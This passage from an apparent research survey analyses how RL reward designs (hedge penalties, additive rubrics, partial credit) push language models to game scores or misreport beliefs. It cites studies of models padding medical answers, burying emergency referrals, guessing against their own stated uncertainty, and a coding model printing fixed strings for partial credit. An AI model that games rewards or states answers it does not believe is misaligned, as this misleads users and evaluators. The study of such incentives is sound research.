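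Without this penalty, the captions had 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words, and with it they had 0.89. In a 250-word caption, that is an average fall from about 4.4 hedges to 2.2, close to the two that the quota allows without a penalty. Hallucinations went from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80, so the lost hedges don't seem to have become false claims. But the test counts a claim as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it, so replacing "possibly a bakery" with "a bakery" in a description of a blurred shopfront would not count as one.

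A length limit can discourage hedging without a list of hedging phrases. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a TikTok model that rewrites users' search queries, using the video each user has just watched as a clue to what they want. The reward is higher when the rewritten query scores as relevant to videos that people clicked on. During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week while the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues traced this partly to hedging, which inflated the relevance score because a query that mentions two things the user might have meant can look relevant to videos about either.

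The researchers added a mild penalty for length and another for rewrites that reached the length limit. In a controlled comparison on one week of data, the penalties cut the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the share of rewrites that reached the limit from 82% to 38%. The relevance score for clicked videos also rose, from 0.374 to 0.394, so the long rewrites had not been the best way to raise it. The hedging lowered search quality but didn't mislead anyone, because nobody reads these queries as statements of fact.

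### The cost of penalising hedges

A phrase counter also penalizes warranted uncertainty in captions. *ClaimDiff-RL* tries to leave room for it by allowing some hedges without penalty, but the quota depends on the caption's length, not on the image. A 270-word caption is allowed three hedges whether it describes a sharp photograph that may not need them or a dim, cluttered one in which eight details may be unclear. GRPO compares captions of the same image, so among otherwise equally good captions, it reinforces those that stay within the quota, even if the others describe the uncertainty more accurately.

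Once a model has used up its quota of hedges, another hedge can lower the reward about as much as an error. Suppose the judge finds ten differences and the caption is level with the reference, which gives it a reward of 0.5. A false claim then lowers the reward by 0.05, and an excess hedge lowers it by 0.048. A model over the quota therefore gets a higher expected reward by stating its guess as fact, unless it is at least 95% sure that the guess is wrong. With only five differences, a false claim lowers the reward twice as much, and stating the guess as fact gives the higher expected reward when the guess is more than about 52% likely to be right.

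The counter also produces both false positives and false negatives. Its list includes "around", and the only grammatical filter *ClaimDiff-RL* describes is for "or", so "people sitting around a table" could count as a hedge. It would miss "a reddish awning" or "a colourful awning", and the experimenters acknowledge that models may learn to hedge in ways the counter doesn't detect.

The judge's own rule is better targeted, because the judge looks at the image before deciding whether a hedge is justified. But the rule tests whether the image is ambiguous to the judge, and a captioner with weaker vision may be unsure of a colour that the judge sees clearly. If that captioner is 55% sure that the awning is red, "red or orange" is an accurate account of its belief, but the judge counts it as an error. "Red" would be right 55% of the time, so the model scores higher on average if it answers "red"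 and doesn't report its doubt.

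## Rubrics that add up points

For a question that calls for medical advice or a long explanation, trainers often give the judge a checklist instead of a reference answer. The checklist is a rubric, and the model earns points for each criterion that the judge finds satisfied. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and science questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and these labels carried weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second language model judged whether a response met each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earned:

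reward = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the judge finds it satisfied and 0 otherwise. The rubric words pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a response earns those points by steering clear of the error. Exact-match reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a holistic version, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. The model trained on these ratings scored 35.9% on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades responses against physician-written criteria. A model trained on ratings against a reference answer scored 31.7%, and one trained on ratings with neither a rubric nor a reference scored 23.9%. Gunjal and colleagues found the weighted sum easier to control but sometimes brittle. According to *How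 Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), summing or averaging is still the default way to combine the judge's scores.

### Why a sum can favour an incoherent answer

Suppose a model thinks a patient has a viral illness that needs rest (probability 0.4), a bacterial illness that needs drug A (0.3) or a bacterial illness that needs drug B (0.3). The rubric gives half a point each for the right diagnosis and the right treatment.

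| Answer | Diagnosis right | Treatment right | Both right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral, rest | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bacterial, drug A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Bacterial, drug B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Bacterial, rest | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

The best report is "bacterial, rest", although the model is certain that at least one half of it is wrong. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected reward is

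Σ *w*ᵢ × P(the response meets criterion *i*) / Σ *w*ᵢ.

This formula uses only the separate probability of each criterion, so it makes no difference whether the response can ever meet two criteria together. The booking for five nights in Paris came out ahead for the same reason, even though the model was sure the user had never taken that trip.

Changing the weights doesn't help. If the diagnosis is worth *w* and the treatment 1 − *w*, "viral, rest" earns 0.4 on average, "bacterial, drug A" earns 0.3 + 0.3*w*, and "bacterial, rest" earns 0.4 + 0.2*w*. So "bacterial, rest", the impossible pair, has the highest expected reward for every *w* between 0 and 1.

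Statisticians encountered this problem long before anyone trained language models on rubrics. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) considers programs that attach several labels to one item. If the score counts errors label by label, the best prediction depends only on each label's own probability, even when the labels depend on one another, but if every label must be right, the best prediction is the most probable combination. Lember and Koloydenko (2010) discuss the same choice for sequences, such as labelling every position in a stretch of DNA, in *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*. They note that Rabiner warned in a well-known 1989 tutorial that the sequence with the most correct positions on average can have probability zero.

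Such a sequence can still be useful to someone who needs each label separately. But a patient needs a treatment that fits the illness, so the diagnosis and treatment matter more as a pair than separately.

This can happen only if the model's belief is also fairly divided among combinations. If one combination has a probability above 1/2, each of its parts does too, so reporting it gives the highest expected score under any weights. If the parts are independent, the most probable combination is also the best report, because it is made up of the most probable value of each part.

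In free text, the model can also mention both illnesses and all three treatments. If the criteria only check for mentions, this answer earns the full point whichever case is true, as with the containment reward for lists. The model also has an incentive to add unhelpful remarks. Under Gunjal and colleagues' weights, adding a remark raises the expected reward if its chance of satisfying an optional criterion is more than three times its chance of falling into a pitfall. If no pitfall covers the remark, adding it can't lower the reward.

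### What models learn from a weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric reward can rise without the answers improving. The judge may give points the response hasn't earned, or the rubric may reward the wrong things even when the judge applies it correctly.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Gunjal and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts were not used in training, then graded the same responses against the same criteria. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the stronger judge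 agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They called a new credit incorrect if all three language models on a panel rejected it. With the weak judge, the incorrect share of new credits, weighted by points, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The share rose similarly for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medicine with the weak judge. Each setting had only one training run, and the panel included no humans, though its verdicts agreed with those of medical and science experts about as well as human graders usually agree with each other.

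Mahmoud and colleagues then used a language model to sort 53,447 incorrect credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the judge had passed a compound criterion that the response met only in part, such as a request for three items when the response gave two. In 34.6%, the judge had credited something the response never stated, and in 29.4% it had accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the exact claim. The judges had instructions to fail a criterion if any required part was missing. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

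Even with the stronger judge, training produced answers that did better on the rubric but were worse overall. After a model was trained on medicine with that judge, panel members who saw the rubric preferred its answer to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

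Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something. Only 8.6% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence-based points the model earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance points it earned fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

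Factual correctness scores could have fallen because the model made more claims, each as reliable as before. This is a simpler explanation than the model learning to say what it doesn't believe. The judges scored answers by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer would score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues also followed individual questions through training, and their results fit this explanation. As the answers to a question met more presence-based criteria, the number of wrong claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of wrong claims did not (−0.01).

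### Higher scores and less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an even sharper split between the score and the quality of the answers. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO, using an ordinary weighted sum, and measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response clearly states an emergency referral. None of the appropriateness criteria appeared in training, and a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both tests.

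Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the response not bury the referral in verbose text. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early in training. In a repeat of the experiment, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

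The obvious possible causes are the length of the answers, the choice of judge and the amount of training. The table shows several attempts to fix the problem while still adding up the scores for each criterion. A KL penalty lowers the model's reward as its output probabilities move away from those it started with.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
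| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, moderate KL penalty | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control doesn't completely rule out length as a cause. The strong KL penalty recovered most of the lost appropriateness, but it did so by preventing most of the learning. The training questions don't seem to be the cause, because a model trained only to imitate high-scoring responses from the same collection scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model.

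Changing the evaluating judge changed the size of the result but not its direction. DeepSeek recorded a fall of 28 points, while a judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a fall of 8.2, from 78.0 to 69.8. Two judges who saw no rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in about two-thirds of decided comparisons and the other in nearly all. The claim that training made the medical answers less appropriate is therefore much better supported than the 28-point figure.

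The experimenters also measured the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without analysing it added 7.3 points. Three other edits changed the reward by less than a point: naming only the item's topic (−0.4), recommending an unwarranted high-risk test (+0.3), and deleting the most important advice (−0.9). These three changes are no larger than noise, since paraphrasing the answer without altering its meaning added 1.1 points. If the effects add up, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item gains more than six points.

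According to the paper, this happens because criteria with the same weight add the same number of points, however hard they are to meet. A correct decision about urgent care may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, which the model can almost always produce. A model that can't reliably make the decision therefore scores higher by concentrating on such reminders.

Both this experiment and the one by Mahmoud and colleagues show models earning points without giving better answers, but they don't by themselves show models answering against their beliefs. For example, a model can give a reminder to drink water a high probability of being true, however little the reminder helps. Neither study measured the probabilities that the model gave to competing diagnoses or treatments. Mahmoud and colleagues did compare how probable the model found a whole response with and without the rubric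 in its prompt, and they used the gap to decide when to stop training. But that comparison measures how far the model has absorbed the rubric, not which diagnosis it thinks most likely.

### Groups of criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric, which scores criteria in groups. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For deciding how urgently a patient needs care, the stages are ruling out dangerous causes, working out what is wrong, and deciding what should happen next. A response earns the combined weight of a group's criteria only if it meets all of them. The language model also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, under which the response earns nothing for the group if it makes a particular mistake, such as delaying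 urgent care.

This makes scoring within a group exact match again. Let *W* be the group's share of the total weight. The expected reward from the group is *W* times the probability that the response meets all its criteria, so the joint probability now matters. If one group contains both the diagnosis and the treatment of the patient above, "viral, rest" earns 0.40 on average, "bacterial, drug A" earns 0.30, and "bacterial, rest" earns nothing. The best report is again the combination the model finds most probable, because every wrong pair receives the same score, as we would expect from Gneiting's theorem.

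Grouping also changes which improvements raise the expected reward most. If the criteria are independent, a small increase in the chance of meeting one of them raises the expected reward by that increase times *W* times the product of the other criteria's probabilities. In a group of four equally weighted criteria, the increase is multiplied by one-eighth of *W* if the model has a 50% chance of meeting each of the other three, and by about 73% of *W* if it has a 90% chance. Under a plain sum, the multiplier is always a quarter of *W*. An easy remark that meets one criterion therefore adds very little expected reward when the model will probably fail the group anyway.

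The results of editing the untrained model's answers are consistent with this. When the experimenters grouped the original criteria without rewording them, naming an item no longer raised the reward (−0.3 points, compared with +7.3 under the sum). Under the full ProRubric, naming an item added 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, and recommending a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2, which is a very weak deterrent.

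The next table gives the results after training, including several variants that show which parts of the remedy mattered.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
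| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| Original criteria, one holistic rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the sum had lost, and the answers were only about a tenth shorter, so length can't explain much of that gain. But giving each group partial credit on a four-level scale worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did the holistic rating. The experiment therefore supports no longer awarding points for each criterion separately. It doesn't show that all-or-nothing credit within groups helped, and the paper doesn't claim that it did. The theoretical guarantee still applies only to the all-or-nothing version, because partial credit within a group can again favour a compromise answer.

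Using a single group would extend the guarantee to the whole rubric, but it weakens the training signal. About two-thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compared had identical rewards.

The reward still adds up points across groups when there are several. If the diagnosis belongs to one group and the treatment to another, "bacterial, rest" is back at 0.50 and is again the best report. Sorting by stage could easily separate the two, since diagnosis comes before treatment. Adding material for another group can also still earn points. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, and their appropriateness remained 17 points below the untrained model's.

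Scoring small groups of positions together isn't always better than scoring each position separately. Rabiner had suggested scoring overlapping pairs or triples of neighbouring positions in a sequence to avoid impossible answers. Lember and Koloydenko show that scoring pairs can produce an impossible sequence when scoring single positions gives a possible one, and their experiments suggest that this is not rare.

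Grouping can also fail because of the judge. It turns simple criteria into compound ones, and judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study often passed compound criteria that the response met only in part. If a judge passes a group when only some of its criteria are met, the model again has an incentive to satisfy just those.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence that strict rules can do harm. They marked some criteria as prerequisites for others so that, for example, a response gets credit for using evidence well only if its facts are right. Blocking the dependent credit completely gave an average score of 64.0 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for simply adding up the points. Lv and colleagues argue that strict blocking is brittle when the judge is unreliable. A softer version, which reduces the dependent credit according to how doubtful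 the prerequisite is, scored 72.6.

Even with a perfect judge, a prerequisite and a group have different effects. If the treatment counts only when the diagnosis is right, "bacterial, rest" falls to 0.30 in the patient example, and the best report becomes "bacterial, drug A", at 0.45. This answer is coherent, but the model still thinks "viral, rest" is more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and sets the whole reward to zero when a response fails any essential criterion. Marking both the diagnosis and the treatment as essential would make "viral, rest" the best report. The paper's models scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models trained only on checkable final answers, but the two methods differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this rule.

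*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of points with an estimate of the response's overall quality, based on which criteria it meets and how hard each one is. Two responses with the same number of points can therefore get different estimates. But meeting one more criterion always raises the estimate, so the model still has a reason to add material.

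### Incomplete rubrics or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one often preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to incomplete rubrics. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should contain but hard to list every way an answer can be bloated, tangential or subtly false, so many faults lose no points. Their evidence is correlational, and they suggest testing this explanation by adding negative criteria or changing the weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the disagreement between judges to adding up points, because a sum lets a response make up for a missed decision with easier points.

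Its strongest evidence is the word-for-word grouping, which leaves every criterion unchanged. The holistic rating is less clear-cut, since a judge who gives one overall mark can consider faults that the rubric doesn't list. ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements that the original criteria didn't contain.

Another result in the same paper supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The experimenters added one criterion to every checklist, that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With points still added up as before, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as from grouping. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The experimenters don't count this as part of their method because the new criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' test. That is a fair reason to leave it out of the headline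 result, but the gains also show that a missing criterion caused some of the damage.

The balance differs between fields. On a test of appropriateness that applied the same criteria to every field, the sum lowered the score by 7.1 points in dialogue and 11.2 in science but raised it by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the paper leaves open. In a single run, word-for-word grouping brought dialogue back to the untrained model's level but recovered only 2.6 points in science. Science rubrics already require substantial work, such as deriving a threshold energy, and simply naming an item earned nothing. Adding correct material that no criterion required still raised the reward by 10.8 points, perhaps because it satisfied criteria the original answer had missed.

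The two explanations are compatible, since a sum lets extra material make up for a missed decision and an incomplete rubric lets the model add that material without a penalty. But the sum alone is enough to produce the incoherent diagnosis, which would remain the best report even with a perfect judge and a rubric that covered both the diagnosis and the treatment. A third criterion, requiring the treatment to fit the diagnosis, would rule it out if it were worth more than 0.05 points. The best reports would then be "bacterial, drug A" and "bacterial, drug B", though the model thinks each is less likely than "viral, rest".

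## How to check whether answers depart from beliefs

Suppose a model answers 1912 before training with partial credit and 1921 afterwards. The change fits the incentive in the first year example, but it isn't yet evidence of a misreport. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different combinations of losses and beliefs can lead to the same choice. The model may now think 1921 is most likely, or it may still favour 1912 but have learned that 1921 scores better on average.

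Training can change beliefs. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) argues that a model trained only on how someone reacts can take on the belief that explains the reaction. A model may also misunderstand what the question asks for, in which case its answer reveals little about its belief.

Compromise answers may also come from habit. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that models scoring clinical material drift towards the middle of the scale. Showing them scored examples reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it, and it persisted without the clinical wording in the prompt. A model that answers 1922 when it suspects 1920 or 1924 might do so however its answers were rewarded.

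### Ways to estimate a belief

Asking the same question many times and counting the answers reveals a model's beliefs only if its answers vary in line with its uncertainty. Reinforcement learning tends to make them vary less. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward is enough by itself to make outputs collapse onto a few outcomes. With half credit for near misses, a perfectly trained model would answer 1921 every time. Anyone who took the frequencies for its belief would conclude that it was certain of 1921 and mistake the misreport for an honest answer.

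Reading the model's probabilities for the next word avoids the sampling noise but not this problem. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities for the first word of the output grew steadily more concentrated during training.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, show how far training can move this measure. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games with known odds. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed, the key never works, and only a hammer will open the chest. If the key has failed *k* times, the probability that the lock has changed is

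0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^*k*),

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The models had learned from a player who switched to the hammer with exactly this probability. Before reinforcement learning, they put 22% on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two, so their word probabilities were an almost perfect record of the correct belief.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the models with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If the lock has changed with probability *p*, the hammer wins with probability *p* and another try with the key wins with probability 0.8(1 − *p*), so the hammer is the better bet once *p* passes about 0.44. After training, the models gave the hammer a probability of 10% after one failure and 77% after two. Both figures had moved towards the better bet, although the evidence in the game was the same as before. The probabilities now reflected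 what the models had learned to do, so they could no longer be used to measure what the models believed about the lock.

Asking for a probability in a separate question that the reward never scores partly avoids this problem. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability captures everything the model knows about the diagnosis, also knowing the decision should not help predict the truth. It did help, so the models had information they had left out of their stated probabilities, but the gap was small for the strongest models. Passing this check proves little by itself, since a model that picked both its probabilities and its decisions at random would also pass.

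Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening and the party game Werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision under stated payoffs. They tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict all the replies. This number predicted the most capable models' replies well, and a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set. Weaker models responded differently to mathematically equivalent payoffs, such as a bet and a pair of penalties for errors.

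Asking a model for its probability still has two difficulties. Yamin and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may teach a model to state distorted probabilities, so a question that measured belief well before training may not do so afterwards. The belief can also change between conversations. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability, the line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the replies. A probability from a fresh conversation may therefore differ from the belief behind the graded answer, even if the model is honest in both.

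Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the model's internal activity. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) mentions a probe that kept working through a collapse during reinforcement learning, which suggests that some internal information remains when the output changes. But a probe usually needs labelled examples, and Yamin and colleagues note that these labels bring in outside information that the model may not be using.

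The last option is to use a task like the chest puzzle, where the experimenter can calculate the correct probabilities, which don't shift during training. But these probabilities are what the model should believe, and a model that misreads the evidence believes something else.

### Agents that answer while several answers are open

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, used both a stated belief and a calculated one. They tested three small models that can read images on games in which the model gathers evidence and decides when to answer. In one game, it looks for a red cylinder under four cups, lifting one cup at a time. Before each move, the model states its belief by listing the answers it still considers possible, such as "cups 2, 4". For most of the games, the simulator calculates the exact probability of every answer from what the model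 has seen. The tasks set in simulated kitchens have no exact probabilities, so there Sin and colleagues checked whether the model had met the task's requirements for evidence.

The models were instructed to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. Depending on the model and the games, they still answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own line named several possibilities. When the line named a single answer, they gave that answer at least 96% of the time. So they seldom contradicted a definite belief, but they did guess while stating that several answers were possible.

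Sin and colleagues blame rewards that depend only on the final answer, because a lucky guess then scores as well as an answer backed by evidence. Their version rewarded only the correct answer, with a small deduction for time, so partial credit played no role. Guessing also wasn't the best strategy under this reward. With two cups left, a guess is right half the time, while lifting one more cup takes a single turn and lets the agent answer correctly. The reward therefore favoured lifting another cup before answering, but the agents didn't learn to do so from it. The high rates of guessing also come from models that Sin and colleagues had not yet trained. The agents they trained on final answers alone wrote no belief lines, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training makes the contradiction more common.

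The researchers then trained the models with a reward based on the calculated probabilities. With two cups open, naming either one earned about −7 whether or not it was right, and lifting another earned about zero. Answers against an open belief line fell to between 0.1% and 2.2% of the relevant turns, and accuracy rose by 17.1 percentage points on average. The main change was that the models acted on their belief lines more often, since the lines didn't become consistently more accurate.

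In a matched comparison on one model, rewarding the belief line as well made it exactly right on 57% of turns, up from 39%. But when the line named a single answer too early, the model gave that answer 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the extra reward, and overall accuracy didn't improve. Rewarding a stated belief can therefore change both the statement and how the model acts on it.

### Scoring the distribution instead of the answer

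If the model's probabilities are available, a grader can score them directly. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that includes the probability of replying "I don't know". Let *p* be the probability on the correct answer, *w* the total on wrong answers and *d* the probability on "I don't know". With its default weights, the Distributional Correctness Score is

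(*p* − *w*)(1 − *d*).

The score runs from −1 for certainty in a wrong answer to 1 for certainty in the right one, with 0 for a pure "I don't know". Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the last factor equals *p* + *w*, and the score simplifies to *p*² − *w*².

Burns compares two models that each assign 40% probability to the correct answer. One puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Both would get the same result on a test based only on the top answer. Burns applied versions of the score to six models on 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero.

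The score evaluates a model's beliefs but doesn't reward the model for reporting them accurately, and Burns distinguishes the score's aim from that of proper scoring rules. A model that believes one answer is 60% likely and another 40% likely has an expected score of 0.04 if it reports those figures and 0.20 if it claims certainty in the first answer. If it thinks no answer is more than 50% likely, it does best by reporting only "I don't know". Training on the score would therefore push the reported probabilities to extremes and make them a poor measure of the model's beliefs. The score also treats all wrong answers the same, so a model gains nothing by preferring 1921 to 1912 when both are wrong.

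### The test that would settle the matter

To show that partial credit causes misreports, an experimenter would train copies of one model on the same questions and change only the credit for near misses. Before and after training, the experimenter would also ask each copy questions about probability, in several wordings, that never affect its reward. In the first example about years, the best report changes from 1912 to 1921 when the credit passes 0.2, and the rival explanations predict different results.

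| Explanation | Graded answer as the credit passes 0.2 | Separately measured belief |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to the reward | Changes from 1912 to 1921 | Still favours 1912 |
| Training changed the belief | Changes from 1912 to 1921 | Changes to favour 1921 |
| The model has a habit of choosing such years | 1921 at every level of credit | Still favours 1912 |

Adding questions on which the model has different beliefs would make the test stronger. If, on a second question, the model gave the three years probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, 1912 would remain the best report for any near-miss credit below 1. A model that responds to the reward should therefore change its answer on the first question but not on the second. Invented facts with known frequencies would provide another check on the model's beliefs.

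The experimenter would also have to confirm that the model sometimes gives the favoured answer during training. In the chest puzzles, when the hammer was the right choice but appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions in the training games, none of the 90 runs on the normal budget learned to use it. Across all their runs, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found even odds of learning when they expected about 35 groups of attempts to contain a win with the rarer tool. That number is specific to their puzzles, but the need for this check is general. If a model never tries 1922, the experiment can't show whether it would misreport its beliefs if it did.

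No published study appears to have run this test. Several vary the credit but don't measure beliefs. In *Agnostics* (2025), a coding model earned 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave the wrong output. It learned to exploit this, often submitting a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The model probably didn't believe that such a program solved the problem, but the experimenters didn't measure its beliefs. The GeoVista comparison of partial and city-only credit didn't measure beliefs either.

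*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) comes close to this design, but it changes the scoring rule and keeps the questions fixed. The rule concerned declining to answer, not near misses, and appeared in the prompt instead of in training. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*. A model that followed this rule and had fixed beliefs would never decline a question at one value of *t* and answer it at a higher one. Yet one of the 12 models did so on as many as 40% of the questions. Giving the models the probability of being right hardly helped. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0. Poor knowledge of their own beliefs therefore can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't need that knowledge in this part of the experiment.

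### When explaining the incentive makes reports worse

People too can fail to give the best report, even when it is the honest one. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that a red urn had been selected rather than a blue one, and asked them to report it. A student who stated *q* won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red and 1 − *q*² if it was blue. Under this rule, a version of the Brier score, honesty maximises the chance of winning. If the true probability is 0.8, a student who states 0.8 wins 84% of the time, and one who states 0.7 wins 83% of the time.

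All the students heard that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning. Those who also saw the chances of winning attached to each report gave a false report 41.5% of the time. The rate was 32.5% with a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, and 21.7% with no figures at all. "False" here means only that the report differed from the probability on the screen. Among students who saw the figures, false reports tended towards 50%, and several explained that they preferred stating 50%, which wins three times in four whichever urn it is, to taking a gamble.

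In a fourth group, students learned the figures only gradually, from feedback after each round. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. This group is the nearest parallel to a model in training, though a model goes through far more rounds and changes according to its training procedure, not a preference for safe bets. The experiment is a reason not to infer behaviour from a reward formula alone, since a proper score may not produce honest reports and a reward that favours a compromise may not produce one.

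### Whether a compromise answer is dishonest

If the test did find that models answer 1921 while still believing 1912 more likely, someone could still deny that this is a misreport. Decision theory separates an agent's beliefs from its actions, and *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes minimising expected loss as the principled way to get from a distribution to a single value. On this view, 1921 is a sound decision under a known score. A forecaster whose client asks for the smallest average error does nothing wrong by naming a value that she thinks will almost certainly not occur.

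But the client chose the score, whereas the user of a language model has never heard of the half marks and takes "1921" for the model's best guess. The user is unlikely to learn otherwise from the answer's tone, since current reasoning models give their answers with the same certainty whether they are right or guessing, according to MIT's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*.

The reply seems stronger for questions of fact, and it doesn't require any view about the model's intentions. The defence works when the person reading the answer knows how it is scored or would have chosen that scoring, as with a traveller who only needs to be within a few kilometres. It fails for the question about the building, so 1921 is a misreport. Smolin and Wilder note that deceiving someone requires knowingly misleading them, so a misreport isn't necessarily deception. "Probably 1921 or 1922, though 1912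 is the most likely single year" would satisfy both sides, but a grader that accepts only one year gives it no credit.

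## Adding a confidence statement to a partial-credit reward

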